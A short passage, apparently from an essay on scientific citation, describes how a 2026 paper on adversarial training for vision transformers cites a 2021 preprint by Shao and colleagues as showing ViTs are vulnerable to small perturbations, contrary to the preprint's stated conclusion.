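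Other papers now cite the same study for nearly the opposite of its conclusion. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2021 preprint by Shao and colleagues among the works showing that ViTs, like convolutional networks, are vulnerable to small perturbations. The preprint's data support this, since every network in it fails under perturbations of two and a half grey levels.
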